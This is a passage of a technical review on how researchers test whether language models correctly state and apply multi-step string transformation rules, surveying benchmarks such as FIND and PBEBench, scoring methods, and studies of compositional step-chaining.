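A description of a string rule is also a set of instructions, so a grader can score it by following it and checking the outputs. Honovich and colleagues introduced this measure for model-written instructions and called it execution accuracy. They gave each instruction to a model without the examples, had it apply the instruction to 100 new inputs, and compared its answers with the correct ones. Instructions by InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 43.6 on average, while instructions written by people scored 66.4. Those by the original GPT-3 scored 6.5.

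The weakness of this scoring method is that the model carrying out an instruction may not follow it literally. For plurals, InstructGPT's instruction was often to add an "s" to the end of each word. The model given that instruction frequently wrote the correct plural anyway, in one case turning "life" into "lives", so the instruction was scored as if it covered such words.

In a stranger case, the task was to turn sentences into the passive. Almost all of InstructGPT's instructions said to swap the subject and the object, which is incomplete. GPT-3 often wrote only "The friend wrote the following output:", which describes nothing, but its instructions scored higher because this phrase happened to make the model following them rephrase sentences in the passive. Instructions that a charitable reader might accept could also score poorly. When the task was to give an antonym, InstructGPT mostly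 wrote "Reverse the input", and the model following that instruction reversed the letters.

With string pipelines, a grader can avoid most of this by asking for the rule as code and running it. If the rule is stated in ordinary language, a second model can translate it into code, as long as it doesn't see the examples, which it could use to correct the statement. It also helps to have that model translate some descriptions known to be correct, since any failures on those come from the translation.

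The choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of examples. On ten random four-letter strings from the whole alphabet, the incorrect description "delete every b, then reverse" has a 21 percent chance of giving the right output every time. It takes 30 such strings to bring that chance below 1 percent, but the single string "ca" is enough to show the mistake.

*FIND* shows how much a lenient test and a strict one can differ. Schwettmann and colleagues let models try out each hidden function on inputs the models chose, then describe it in both words and code. To test the descriptions in words, an evaluating model had to pick the matching input-output pair from three, two of which came from other functions. To test the code, its outputs were compared with the hidden function's on ten test inputs.

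| Model | Words: picking the right pair out of three | Code: exact match of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.23 |

Guessing gives 0.33 on the first test. Schwettmann and colleagues explain that this test is more forgiving of vague or slightly inaccurate descriptions. Suppose the description is "delete every b, then reverse" and the choices are "cabd" → "dc", "cabd" → "CABD" and "cabd" → "cabdcabd". Following the description gives "dac", which is not one of the outputs, but "dc" is clearly the closest, so the evaluator will probably pick the first pair even though the description omits a step. Mistakes in writing code may also explain some of the gap. These models are old, so their scores indicate little about current ones, but the lenient test still has this weakness.

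*FIND* comes close to directly testing whether models describe pipelines correctly, since most of its string functions are combinations of operations. But it doesn't test whether the models can apply the functions themselves, and it scores each description as a whole. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest that other researchers could use it to check whether models identify the individual components.

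### Predicting what the model will do

In the test by Mayne and colleagues, an observer predicts a model's answers with and without the model's explanation, so the explanation is judged against the model's behaviour. If a model consistently skips the replacement when it transforms strings, "delete every b, then reverse" would get full marks for predicting its outputs, but would be marked wrong if compared with the pipeline.

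The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as health, business and ethics. The second question in a pair typically changed one or two details of the first, such as a patient's age. Explanations raised the accuracy of predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. On average, they achieved 43% of the possible improvement for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

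One of the failures resembles an omitted step. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Its explanation fitted the first answer but left out something that affected the second.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the explanations contained anything an outsider couldn't have supplied. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements were slightly but consistently less useful, with average scores of 0.28 to 0.33 across model families, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for the models' own explanations. Another model that sees the same examples of a string rule may also be able to state the rule just as well. A statement that helps an observer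 is therefore not necessarily evidence that the model that wrote it knows how it gets its answers.

Part of the shortfall arises because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always predicted the most likely answer would have scored only 0.78, while the explanations scored 0.36.

For a string pipeline, this measure depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose a model always applies the a-b-reverse pipeline correctly, and an observer without any statement predicts 20 percent of its outputs. An observer who follows the statement "delete every b, then reverse" will be right on 32 percent of four-letter strings made from a, b, c and d, which gives a score of (0.32 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.15. On four-letter strings from the whole alphabet, the same observer will be right 85 percent of the time, and the score rises to about 0.82. The researchers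 also note that a good average on their measure may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

### Scoring the steps

A grader who only counts wrong outputs cannot tell a dropped replacement from a misordered one, and so also has to compare the steps.

The following score is an illustration constructed here, not a published measure for pipelines. It has three parts:

- *Step recall* is the share of the pipeline's steps that the statement names.
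- *Step precision* is the share of the statement's steps that belong to the pipeline.
- *Order agreement* looks at pairs of steps that do not commute. Among the pairs for which the statement names both steps, it is the share that the statement puts in the right order.

In the a-b-reverse pipeline, the replacement and the deletion are the only two steps whose relative order affects the output. If a statement leaves one of them out, there is no order to check. The last column of the table gives the share of correct outputs on all 256 four-letter strings made from a, b, c and d.

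| Statement | Step recall | Step precision | Order agreement | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every a and every b, then reverse | 1/3 | 1/2 | – | 100% |
| Reverse, replace a with b, delete b | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1/1 | 100% |
| Delete b, then reverse | 2/3 | 2/2 | – | 32% |
| Replace a with b, then reverse | 2/3 | 2/2 | – | 6% |
| Delete b, replace a with b, reverse | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/1 | 32% |

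The merged statement is always right, yet it has the lowest recall and precision of the five. "Delete every a and every b" matches neither the replacement nor the deletion, so only the reversal counts as a match. If the grader splits it into "delete every a" and "delete every b", the second part matches the deletion, and recall and precision rise to 2/3. That precision is still lower than that of "replace every a with b, then reverse", which is wrong on 94 percent of the strings. The misordered statement has perfect recall and precision, so its error shows up only in order agreement.

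Published results also show that a model can name most of a function's rules and still get the function wrong, so a score for individual rules can badly overstate the quality of the whole description. Hua and colleagues compare a model's list of rules with the shortest correct list, using the same definitions of recall and precision, and separately check whether the model's list reproduces all the examples. In one of their harder settings, with ten functions of three rules each, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered 22 of the 30 rules, a recall of 73 percent, but only one of its ten lists reproduced all the examples. The model dates from early 2025, and the rules apply side by side according to the surrounding letters, not as steps in a pipeline.

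*InductionBench* also counts a split rule as an error. If the correct list has a single rule for "c after ab" and the model gives separate rules for "c after aab", "c after bab" and "c after cab", none of the three matches. That is reasonable for *InductionBench*, where the aim is to find the shortest description, but a test of correctness has to check what the split rules do. In this example, they miss a string that begins with "abc".

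It is safest to run the statement first and compare its steps with the pipeline's only if it fails. If the statement is equivalent to the pipeline, any missing step has been merged or was redundant, not dropped. If it fails, the grader can look for the smallest change that makes it correct. For the pipeline "replace every a with b, delete every b, reverse", the statement "Delete every b, then reverse" becomes correct when the replacement is added at the front, which confirms that a step is missing. This method doesn't always identify the error. "Delete every b, replace every a with b, reverse" can be fixed either by swapping the first two steps or by adding another deletion after the replacement. Since the statement already names all three steps, it is more natural to call it misordered.

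### A minimum direct test

A direct test of whether models describe multi-step string rules correctly needs to combine these precautions:

1. **Choose the allowed steps and inputs.** The experimenter lists the possible steps, the alphabet and the maximum length of strings and pipelines, and gives this information to the model. With ten possible steps and pipelines of up to three, there are 1,110 candidates. Running all of them on the 1,364 strings of up to five letters from a four-letter alphabet takes about 1.5 million runs, a small job for a computer.
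2. **Use identifying examples.** The computer discards every candidate that doesn't fit the examples and checks that the survivors agree on all allowed strings. If they don't, it adds a distinguishing input. Liu, Wan and Liu made a similar check.
3. **Check application first.** The model transforms new strings, including some on which leaving out a step or swapping two steps would change the output. The main analysis should include only the pipelines that the model applies correctly.
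4. **Ask for the statement separately.** The model sees the same examples again, without its earlier answers, and states the rule as an ordered list in words and as code. Asking for both helps to separate a misunderstood rule from a programming mistake.
5. **Score by execution, then by step.** The computer runs each statement on all allowed strings. It sorts the equivalent statements into those that follow the original steps and those that merge, reorder or omit some of them. For the others, the grader records which steps are missing, misordered or wrongly merged.

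The test should include both pipelines whose steps commute and pipelines in which one step feeds or bleeds another. If all the steps commuted, every order would be correct, and a model that listed them at random would appear to describe their order perfectly.

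## Whether models carry out every step

If a model skips a step when it applies a rule, a description that omits the same step accurately reports the model's behaviour, even though it misstates the rule. Researchers therefore have to check which steps the model performs to know whether it skipped a step or only failed to mention it.

A wrong output does not prove that the model skipped a step. A model that answers "d" for "cabd" may have attempted all three steps of the a-b-reverse pipeline and lost a letter.

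### Learning to chain string functions

Yuan and colleagues collected 25 string functions, including removing vowels, doubling every letter, sorting the letters and rotating the string. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on each function separately, then tested whether it could run one function on the output of another. The prompts identified the functions only by number, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about each one in training.

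The next stage was reinforcement learning. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers, without showing it any worked solutions. One version practised on single functions and another on pairs. Yuan and colleagues then tested both versions on functions kept out of this stage.

The version trained on single functions solved about 90 percent of single-function problems, but less than 25 percent of the pairs and almost none of the longer chains. If it had applied both functions in every pair with 90 percent accuracy on each, it would have solved about 81 percent of the pairs. The version trained on pairs solved about 30 percent of the three-function problems and 15 percent of the four-function problems, although it had never been trained on chains that long.

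The researchers used Gemini-2.5-Pro to sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. Before any training on pairs of functions, more than half of the answers ignored the chain, for example by analysing only one function, and more than 35 percent misread how the functions were nested. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to pairs barely changed this. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answers ignored the chain, and 28 percent were correct. The most common error, at 55 percent, was a mistake inside one of the functions.

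One published problem is to remove the vowels from "htoek", double every remaining letter, and then make the letters alternately lower and upper case, so the correct sequence is htk → hhttkk → hHtTkK.

| Training after learning the single functions | Steps performed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Alternate the case | hToEk |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Remove vowels, alternate the case | hTk |
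| Reinforcement learning on pairs | All three | hHtTkK |

"Remove the vowels, then alternate the case" accurately describes what the second model did with this input but misstates the rule.

Conversely, a model can describe a step that it does not carry out. In another problem, the expression joined the outputs of two functions. The same model copied out the whole expression and correctly explained that one of the functions removes vowels. It then decided that this function did not affect the result, and its answer left out the letters that the function should have contributed.

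These models failed to follow a chain of steps written in the prompt. A model given only input-output pairs has to infer the steps, so if its outputs lack one, it has probably inferred a simpler rule. Its description may well lack the same step.

Researchers disagree about how models learn to chain functions. Yuan and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning on the same pairs raised accuracy on three-function problems by less than one percentage point. *Select and Improve* (2026), however, found that on chained arithmetic problems, reinforcement learning helped with chains of three to five parts only if the model had already seen two-part chains during fine-tuning. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, also trace the ability to fine-tuning. They found that a few examples were enough if no shortcut could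 solve them, while ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect.

Despite their disagreement, the studies found that models could know every step and still fail to carry out the chain. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, saw this for individual functions in experiments modelled on those of Yuan and colleagues. When they withheld a function from reinforcement learning, the model could use it in chains only after practice on chains that contained it, not after more practice with the function alone.

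### Long chains of familiar functions

A *code world model* is a language model that has learned to simulate a running program. It writes out each command and then the value of every variable after that command, so readers can inspect its intermediate results. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) tested such a model on the string functions from Yuan and colleagues. Rahmani kept only the 15 functions that the model got right at least 90 percent of the time, and its average accuracy on these was 95.3 percent. Rahmani then built 100 random chains of each length from them.

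| Functions in the chain | Expected if each step succeeds 95.3% of the time | Measured | Measured after rewriting the failed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% | 78% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% | 63% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% | 43% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% | 28% |

The second column, calculated for this report, assumes that the steps are independent. The measured accuracy falls much faster than the calculated accuracy. Under the same assumption, 25 percent accuracy on chains of five corresponds to only about 76 percent accuracy per step, so the functions were harder for the model inside a chain than on their own.

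Skipped steps are probably not the main reason. The model got all 70 chains of five functions right when the same kind of nesting was used with other types of data, such as numbers, lists and sets. Rahmani's explanation is that language models read text in chunks called *tokens* rather than letter by letter. The same characters can fall into different tokens depending on what surrounds them. For example, "-." is a single token on its own, but it is not one of the tokens in "a-.-.b", and the model failed to split that string at "-.". Every step of a string pipeline can rearrange the tokens in this way.

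The last column of the table fits this explanation. Rahmani rewrote the failed programs to put intermediate results on separate lines and to spell out some string operations character by character. This fixed only 3 to 5 chains in every hundred. If the model had mainly been losing track of the nesting, the rewriting should have helped more. There may be other causes. Several of the functions in the original set make the string longer, so later steps often have more text to process, which doesn't happen with true-or-false values.

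In a second experiment by Rahmani, the model did depart from the list of steps. The programs shuffled the values of five variables up to 128 times. A simplified example with three variables shows the typical error. The values were a = 6, b = 8 and c = 6, and the next line of the program was "a, b, c = b, a, c". The model instead wrote "a, b, c = c, a, b" and then correctly worked out the result of the line it had written.

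When the model had to write its own commands, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. It was still right 90 percent of the time after 128 shuffles if Rahmani inserted the correct command each time and left it to fill in only the resulting values. The model therefore had much more trouble keeping to the list of commands than carrying them out. Rahmani tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same programs, and it also did worse as they grew longer.

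The difference between doing steps one at a time and doing them in a chain is even larger in Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 21 functions based on the same set, using 200,000 single functions and 200,000 chains of two. They then asked it for chains of five, with every intermediate string written out. One chain sorts the letters of "bnqi", shifts them three places along the alphabet, shifts them three places again, alternates the case and moves the last letter to the front:

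bnqi → binq → elqt → hotw → hOtW → WhOt

Shin and colleagues kept only chains in which every function affects the final answer, so the model could not skip a step and still be right.

Reinforcement learning on these chains failed at first because the model never produced a correct one to reinforce. But when a simple program gave the model one function at a time and passed each answer on to the next question, 77 percent of the resulting five-step sequences were correct. After brief fine-tuning on those sequences, including the incorrect ones, reinforcement learning began to work and accuracy rose steadily.

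The same study includes a test with Bash, a language in which programmers join text-processing commands into pipelines. The prompt lists the steps in English, and the model writes the code. For example, "Output the first 5 lines", then "sort in descending order", becomes "head -5 | sort -r". The order matters because sorting first would give the top five lines of the whole file. Shin and colleagues taught a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, 119 commands individually, but left 30 of them out of its training pipelines. On new pipelines of two to six commands, the model was right 88 percent of the time if all the commands had appeared in training pipelines, 73 percent if one had not, and 46 percent if none had. So even when a model only has to turn a complete list of steps into code, it can get a step wrong in a sequence that it knows well in isolation.

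### Doing one task out of two

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, counted how often a model performs exactly one step of a pair, which none of the studies above did. They used words instead of letters, with symbols standing for simple tasks. An asterisk before two words means that each should become its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words means that they should swap places, so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". The models had to work out what the symbols meant from examples in the prompt, some showing one task and some showing both.

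The two tasks commute, so no output can reveal a wrong order, but each omission leaves its own mark:

| Output for "* Rich Humble #" | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| Proud Poor | Both tasks |
| Poor Proud | Opposites only |
| Humble Rich | Swap only |

Liu and colleagues put 10 examples of swapping and 5 of the combination in the prompt, and varied the number of examples of opposites. As that number rose, more of the outputs gave opposites only, and fewer gave the swap or the combination. The trend was the same when they removed the swapping examples. Adding examples of the combination had the reverse effect. The researchers conclude that the models often treated the question as another case of whichever task they matched it to, and were more likely to match it to a task with many examples.

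Examples of the individual tasks usually made models worse at combining them, which is surprising because such examples ought to help. Across 12 models and nine combinations of tasks, accuracy generally fell as the researchers added single-task examples and rose as they added examples of the combination. For Llama-13B, average accuracy dropped by 7.5 percent when the number of examples of each single task went from 2 to 30. Larger models were less affected on easy combinations, but their accuracy again fell substantially on harder ones such as opposites and swapping.

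The symbols seem to have caused much of the confusion. When the researchers changed the symbols in the combined examples and the question so they no longer matched those in the single-task examples, adding more single-task examples made little difference. They also compared the internal activity of one model, Mistral-7B, on questions that required one task and questions that required both. For opposites and swapping, the activity was as similar between the two groups as within each group. For opposites and past tenses, which the model combined well, the activity differed between the groups. This fits the idea that the model failed to detect that it had to do both tasks, although similar activity doesn't prove it.

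The examples for a string pipeline can form a similar mixture. In "bcd" → "dc", replacing a with b changes nothing, so the pair also fits the rule "delete every b, then reverse". If the finding carries over, a prompt with mostly such pairs could lead a model to skip the replacement even when a few other pairs show that it is needed. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to control how many examples each step changes, as well as whether the examples are enough to identify the rule.

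They tested whether showing the intermediate result helps, by rewriting the combined examples in the form "* Rich Humble # → Poor Proud # → Proud Poor". They also tried a more explicit layout that numbers the steps and puts each single-task example in its proper place, with question marks where a step is missing. The table gives the average accuracy of five of the models over all nine combinations, with 30 examples of each single task and 2 of the combination.

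| Model | Answers only | With intermediate results | With numbered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B | 56.2% | 51.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 70B | 71.3% | 85.9% | 88.7% |

Intermediate results helped 7 of the 12 models and hurt the other 5, all older models. Numbered steps helped 11 of the 12, so the weaker models had often lacked a clear indication of which example belonged to which step.

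In one error where the model wrote out intermediate results, it correctly turned "* Grow Respect #" into "Shrink Disrespect #". It then only had to swap the words, but it also replaced them with their opposites again, which gave "Respect Grow". A model that swapped the words and never replaced them with their opposites would give the same answer. Someone who saw only that answer would report a missing step, even though the model had performed the step twice. The same ambiguity affects any step that undoes itself when repeated, such as reversing a string, so counts based on final outputs can show which omissions would explain the answers but not that the model made them.

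### Larger models and models that write out their reasoning

Khandelwal and Pavlick give some idea of how these problems vary with model size and type. They counted how often a model failed to combine two steps in cases where it could do each separately. The four tasks were to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, add 100 to a number and double the result, name the capital of the country where a park is located, and give the birth year of a book's author.

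| Model | Failures at the combination |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the instruction-trained version of the largest Llama model did no better than the one with 70 billion parameters. The model with the lowest figure, o4-mini, is a *reasoning model* like DeepSeek-R1, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. But OpenAI does not publish how o4-mini works, so the improvement may have causes other than this written reasoning.

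These failures are on factual and arithmetic questions, and a model that fails to combine the steps may have carried one out wrongly rather than omitted it. The models are also old. Most of the results come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which researchers can train and inspect, and the most recent large general model described here is GPT-5. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so their error rates may be very different. The types of error are probably more useful than the rates, because they show what to check in a new model.

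### Looking for the intermediate result

When a model answers at once, without writing anything first, the only place to look for an intermediate result is inside the network.

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every position in the text, and the model converts the last layer's numbers into a score for each possible next token. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the *logit lens*, which applies that final conversion to an earlier layer's numbers to show how the model would rank the tokens if it stopped there. For each layer, they recorded the ranks of the input x, the intermediate result f(x) and the final answer g(f(x)). The score is one divided by the rank, so first place counts as 1 and tenth place as 0.1.

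Each prompt contained ten examples and a new question, such as "bogus", with the answer "auténtico". The prompts included no instructions, because naming the two steps might have encouraged the model to take them separately. The researchers looked only at questions for which the model could do each step individually.

In the task with Spanish opposites, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters showed clear signs of working in two steps. The English opposite ("authentic" in the example) rose in the ranking in the middle layers, before the Spanish word appeared. In another task, the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, such as 1942 for *Cape Fear*, which Martin Scorsese directed. It got answers right without any sign of the director's name at any layer.

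In 82 percent of cases, the intermediate result either ranked in the top two at some layer or never reached the top ten. Even tasks with the same structure, such as "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double", did not show equally clear intermediate results. A model can do the first task by doubling x and adding 20, without calculating x + 10, and Khandelwal and Pavlick note that their arithmetic tasks may have solutions they did not consider.

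Whether the model took the direct route had little to do with whether it was right. The strength of the intermediate result explained only 22 percent of the variation in accuracy between tasks. The way the model represents words, as points in a space with many dimensions, predicted the route better. The model tended to go directly in tasks where roughly the same shift in this space leads from every input to its answer. The consistency of this shift accounted for 65 percent of the variation between tasks in how strongly the intermediate result appeared. Four other models with up to 13 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

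Here, "direct" means that the researchers found no intermediate result, which is weaker than showing that there was none. The logit lens could have missed one, because it only finds information that the model stores in the same form as its output vocabulary. But a second decoding method gave similar results, and so did an experiment that intervened in the model's internal states. Together, these results are good evidence that the model handled the two kinds of task differently, but they are less conclusive about what happens on the direct route.

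This analysis did not include string rules. The direct route was most common where the model had apparently learned an association between input and answer in training, as it might between a film and a year. It is unlikely to have learned one between "cabd" and "dc". But a model can also avoid the intermediate results of a string pipeline by merging steps. To run the a-b-reverse pipeline, it could read the string from right to left and copy every letter except a and b. This method always gives the right answer without producing intermediate strings such as "cbbd" or "cd".

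If that model stated the three original steps, it would describe the function correctly but not the process it used. "Delete every a and every b, then reverse" would be closer to what it did.

### Written steps as evidence

When a model writes out its intermediate results, each one becomes part of the text it works from to produce the next. This makes them better evidence about the process than a description the model gives afterwards. In Rahmani's experiment with shuffled variables, inserting the correct commands made the later values correct, so the model must have been using the written commands.

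The steps a model writes out can be incomplete. In one answer published by Yuan and colleagues, a model had to interleave the letters of "vptqj" and "nar". It listed the letters v, n, p, a, t, r, q, leaving out the final j. Yet its answer was "vnpartqj", which includes the j and swaps the t and r. The model presumably took the j from the original string, a step it did not write down.

A model can also make mistakes on the way to a correct answer. The model that solved the "htoek" problem first removed the vowels, but then went back to the original string, doubled all five letters and alternated their case, which gave "hHtToOeEkK". It corrected this mistake by starting again from "htk", and repeated much of the work before it answered. "Remove the vowels, double every letter, alternate the case" is a good description of the rule and of the calculation that led to the answer, but it leaves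 out the failed attempt and the repeated work.

A model may also write fewer steps as it gets better. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that reinforcement learning taught a model to merge ordered chains of basic operations into single steps, which it then reused. A model fine-tuned on its own correct solutions also took many shortcuts, but a large share were invalid. Merged steps in a model's working, like those in a description, can therefore be harmless or wrong.

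Researchers can test whether a model relies on a string it has written by changing that string. Suppose a model working on "cabd" has written "cbbd" after the replacement. The researcher edits this to "cbbe" and lets the model continue. If it goes on to "ec", it is working from the written string. If it still answers "dc", it got the answer from somewhere else, even though the written step appeared to produce it.

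## Step sequences that models write from string examples

In most of the experiments on carrying out steps, the prompt gave the model the steps to apply. In *PBEBench*, the model instead has to work out the list of replacements from examples. Researchers can then compare the model's list with the pipeline that produced the examples.

The task comes from the study of sound changes in historical linguistics. In Proto-Tangkhulic, an ancestral language, the word for "snail" was probably "liŋ", and in the modern language Tusom it is "lɯ". The word changed because ŋ disappeared at the end of words and i became ɯ in the same position. The ŋ must have disappeared first, because the i was not at the end of the word until then. In the other order, the modern word would be "li". *PBEBench* uses random letters instead of words, so knowing languages doesn't help.

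### How the generator builds a problem

A program generates random input strings of two to six letters. It then chooses a pattern of one to three letters that occurs in those strings and a random replacement of one to three letters. After applying this step to all the strings, it picks the next pattern from the results, so a step may act on letters that an earlier step introduced. The program keeps a step only if it changes at least one string.

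The researchers built two main sets of problems, and later added 128 problems with 25 or 30 steps.

| | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,008 | 1,216 |
| Examples per problem | 5 | 50 |
| Steps | 2 to 5 | 2 to 20 |
| Letters in the alphabet | 17 | 52, counting capitals |

The generator also checks every pair of steps for feeding, bleeding, counter-feeding and counter-bleeding. A sequence can contain any combination of the four, including none, which makes 16 combinations. The researchers discarded problems whose combination already had enough examples, which left exactly 63 problems per combination in the easier set. Some combinations are too rare at some lengths to balance this way, so the generator drops the balance requirement after 100,000 attempts. The harder set therefore has 64 problems of each length but an uneven mix of interactions.

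The labels describe the steps themselves, so one step counts as feeding a later one if it could do so on some string, even if no such string is among the examples. Baković and Blumenfeld instead define feeding for a particular input.

### A small problem worked by hand

In an invented example in the same format, the hidden steps are "replace c with wa", "replace a with e" and "replace gd with k".

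| Input | After c → wa | After a → e | After gd → k (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wcw | wwaw | wwew | wwew |
| xcgd | xwagd | xwegd | xwek |
| hgdb | hgdb | hgdb | hkb |
| jh | jh | jh | jh |
| uik | uik | uik | uik |

The model gets only the first and last columns, and neither contains an a. The first step creates the a's that the second step turns into e's, a relation called feeding. Someone who compares inputs with outputs will notice that c becomes "we" and "gd" becomes k, and will probably write only those two steps.

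That answer fits all five examples, but it is not equivalent to the original. The original turns "ah" into "eh", while the two-step answer leaves it unchanged. The two give different outputs for every string that contains an "a", which is more than a fifth of the four-letter strings in the 17-letter alphabet.

Two scores measure how good an answer is. The solve rate is the share of problems for which the model's list gives every output correctly:

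solve rate = problems with all outputs correct / all problems

Edit similarity gives partial credit. It uses the edit distance D, which is the number of single letters one must insert, delete or change to turn one string into another, added up over all the examples:

edit similarity = 1 − D(model's outputs, correct outputs) / D(inputs, correct outputs)

The reported figure is the average over all problems. A list that changes nothing scores 0, and one that moves the strings further from the correct outputs scores below 0. In the invented problem, the inputs are 7 edits away from the outputs, which gives these scores:

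| Answer | Wrong outputs | Solved? | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| c → wa, a → e, gd → k | None | Yes | 1 |
| c → we, gd → k | None | Yes | 1 |
| c → we | hgdb, xwegd | No | 1 − 4/7 = 0.43 |
| a → e, c → wa, gd → k | wwaw, xwak | No | 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 |

The last answer has all the right steps in the wrong order, and it gets as many outputs wrong as the answer that leaves "gd" unchanged. Its edit similarity is higher only because its mistakes involve fewer letters, so edit similarity is a poor way to tell what kind of error a model has made.

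The two-step answer gets full marks because the computer runs each list only on the examples in the prompt, not on new strings such as "ah".

### How often models find a working sequence

The researchers set two tasks. In the main one, the model writes the whole sequence of steps. In the other, it receives the correct steps in an order that gives wrong outputs and only has to rearrange them. Any order that reproduces the example outputs counts as correct. The table shows results from single attempts on the easier set and on the 919 reordering problems made from it. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

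| Model | Sequences solved | Edit similarity | Reordering solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 76.5% | 99.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.5% | 69.9% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6% | 65.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41.9% | 50.3% | 77.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 35.8% | 60.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 3.0% | 12.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 1.8% | 9.6% | 36.0% |

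Qwen3-32B does much better with written reasoning. Without it, the model can hardly write any sequences, and it usually fails to put the steps in order even when given the right ones.

GPT-5 and Claude seem to fail in different ways. Every solved problem has an edit similarity of 1, so the average for unsolved problems works out to about 0.15 for GPT-5 and 0.39 for Claude. Many of Claude's failures must have been partly right. GPT-5's were probably often blank, since the computer treats a missing answer as a step that changes nothing. GPT-5 had a limit of 8,192 tokens for its reasoning and answer combined. In a separate test on ten-step problems with the same limit, it solved 39 percent and ran out of tokens on the other 61 percent, so it never gave a wrong answer. With eight times the token limit and a higher reasoning setting, it solved 94 percent. Its 72.4 percent on the easier set is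 therefore probably too low, and many of its failures contain no description to check for a missing step.

More attempts also help because a computer can check each list against the examples and keep one that works. *ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) gave gpt-oss-120b up to 32 attempts and more room for each. The model solved 93.8 percent of the easier set, from all of the two-step problems to 79 percent of the five-step ones. The newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which worked as an agent and could revise its answers, solved 87.2 percent of the easier set but only 24.9 percent of the harder one.

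Long sequences remained difficult for both of the models that the *PBEBench* researchers tested on the harder problems:

| Steps in the original | gpt-oss-120b, 32 attempts | GPT-5, 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | – |
| 10 | 84% | – |
| 15 | 50% | – |
| 20 | 5% | 34% |
| 25 | – | 14% |
| 30 | – | 5% |

Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026, which would probably do much better.

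These figures measure only how well the models state the rules, because the researchers did not first ask them to transform new strings. The benchmark could fairly easily test both abilities by withholding the outputs of a few of the 50 examples in each harder problem and asking the models to supply them.

### Putting given steps in order

GPT-5's results on the two tasks suggest that finding the steps is much harder for it than ordering them. But the reordering problems have at most five steps, so a model can try every possible order, at most 120 in total.

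QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 went through the possible orders and simulated each one. As the number of possible orders rose from 2 to 120, their responses grew from about 7,000 to 28,000 characters, and accuracy fell from nearly 90 percent to around 40 percent. Other models, such as Codestral-22B, reasoned about which steps feed others. They often identified these relationships correctly but drew the wrong conclusion about the order. The models seldom mentioned counter-feeding or counter-bleeding, perhaps because the prompt explained only feeding and bleeding.

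The researchers also report that most models did better on the 242 problems that have just one correct order. Length helps explain this surprising result, since 182 of these problems have only two steps. The order in the prompt is always wrong, so a model can solve a two-step problem by swapping the steps, without understanding how they interact. The models did worse on longer sequences, where the results are more informative.

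### Shorter answers and missing interactions

The comparison of the models' lists with the originals bears most closely on omitted steps. On the easier set, correct answers to short problems usually had as many steps as the original, but correct answers to longer problems often had fewer. Wrong answers varied more in length and were often longer than the original.

*PBEBench* also pooled the correct answers from all the models it tested and checked which interactions they contained. When the original sequence had at least one feeding pair, 72 percent of the correct answers had none. When it had at least one counter-feeding pair, 62 percent of the correct answers had no such pair.

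Every one of these answers reproduced all five outputs, so the figures are not error rates. They also don't show whether the shorter lists give the same outputs as the originals on all strings or only on those five.

The shorter lists probably produce the missing step's effect in some other way. Every step in an original list changes at least one string, so removing a step without changing the others will usually make an output wrong, though a later step can occasionally erase the difference. The obvious way to shorten a list is to merge steps, as "replace c with we" does in the invented problem. That merged step covers the a's that came from c but misses any that were in the string from the start.

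Gaps like this must be common in the easier set. A given letter has about a 30 percent chance of being absent from all of five random strings of two to six letters drawn from a 17-letter alphabet. With 50 strings and 52 letters, as in the harder set, the chance is about 2 percent. On average, a step in the easier set changes fewer than two of the five examples, so there is little evidence for any one step and even less for an interaction between two steps. Given how the generator labels interactions, some of those in the originals may not show up in the examples at all.

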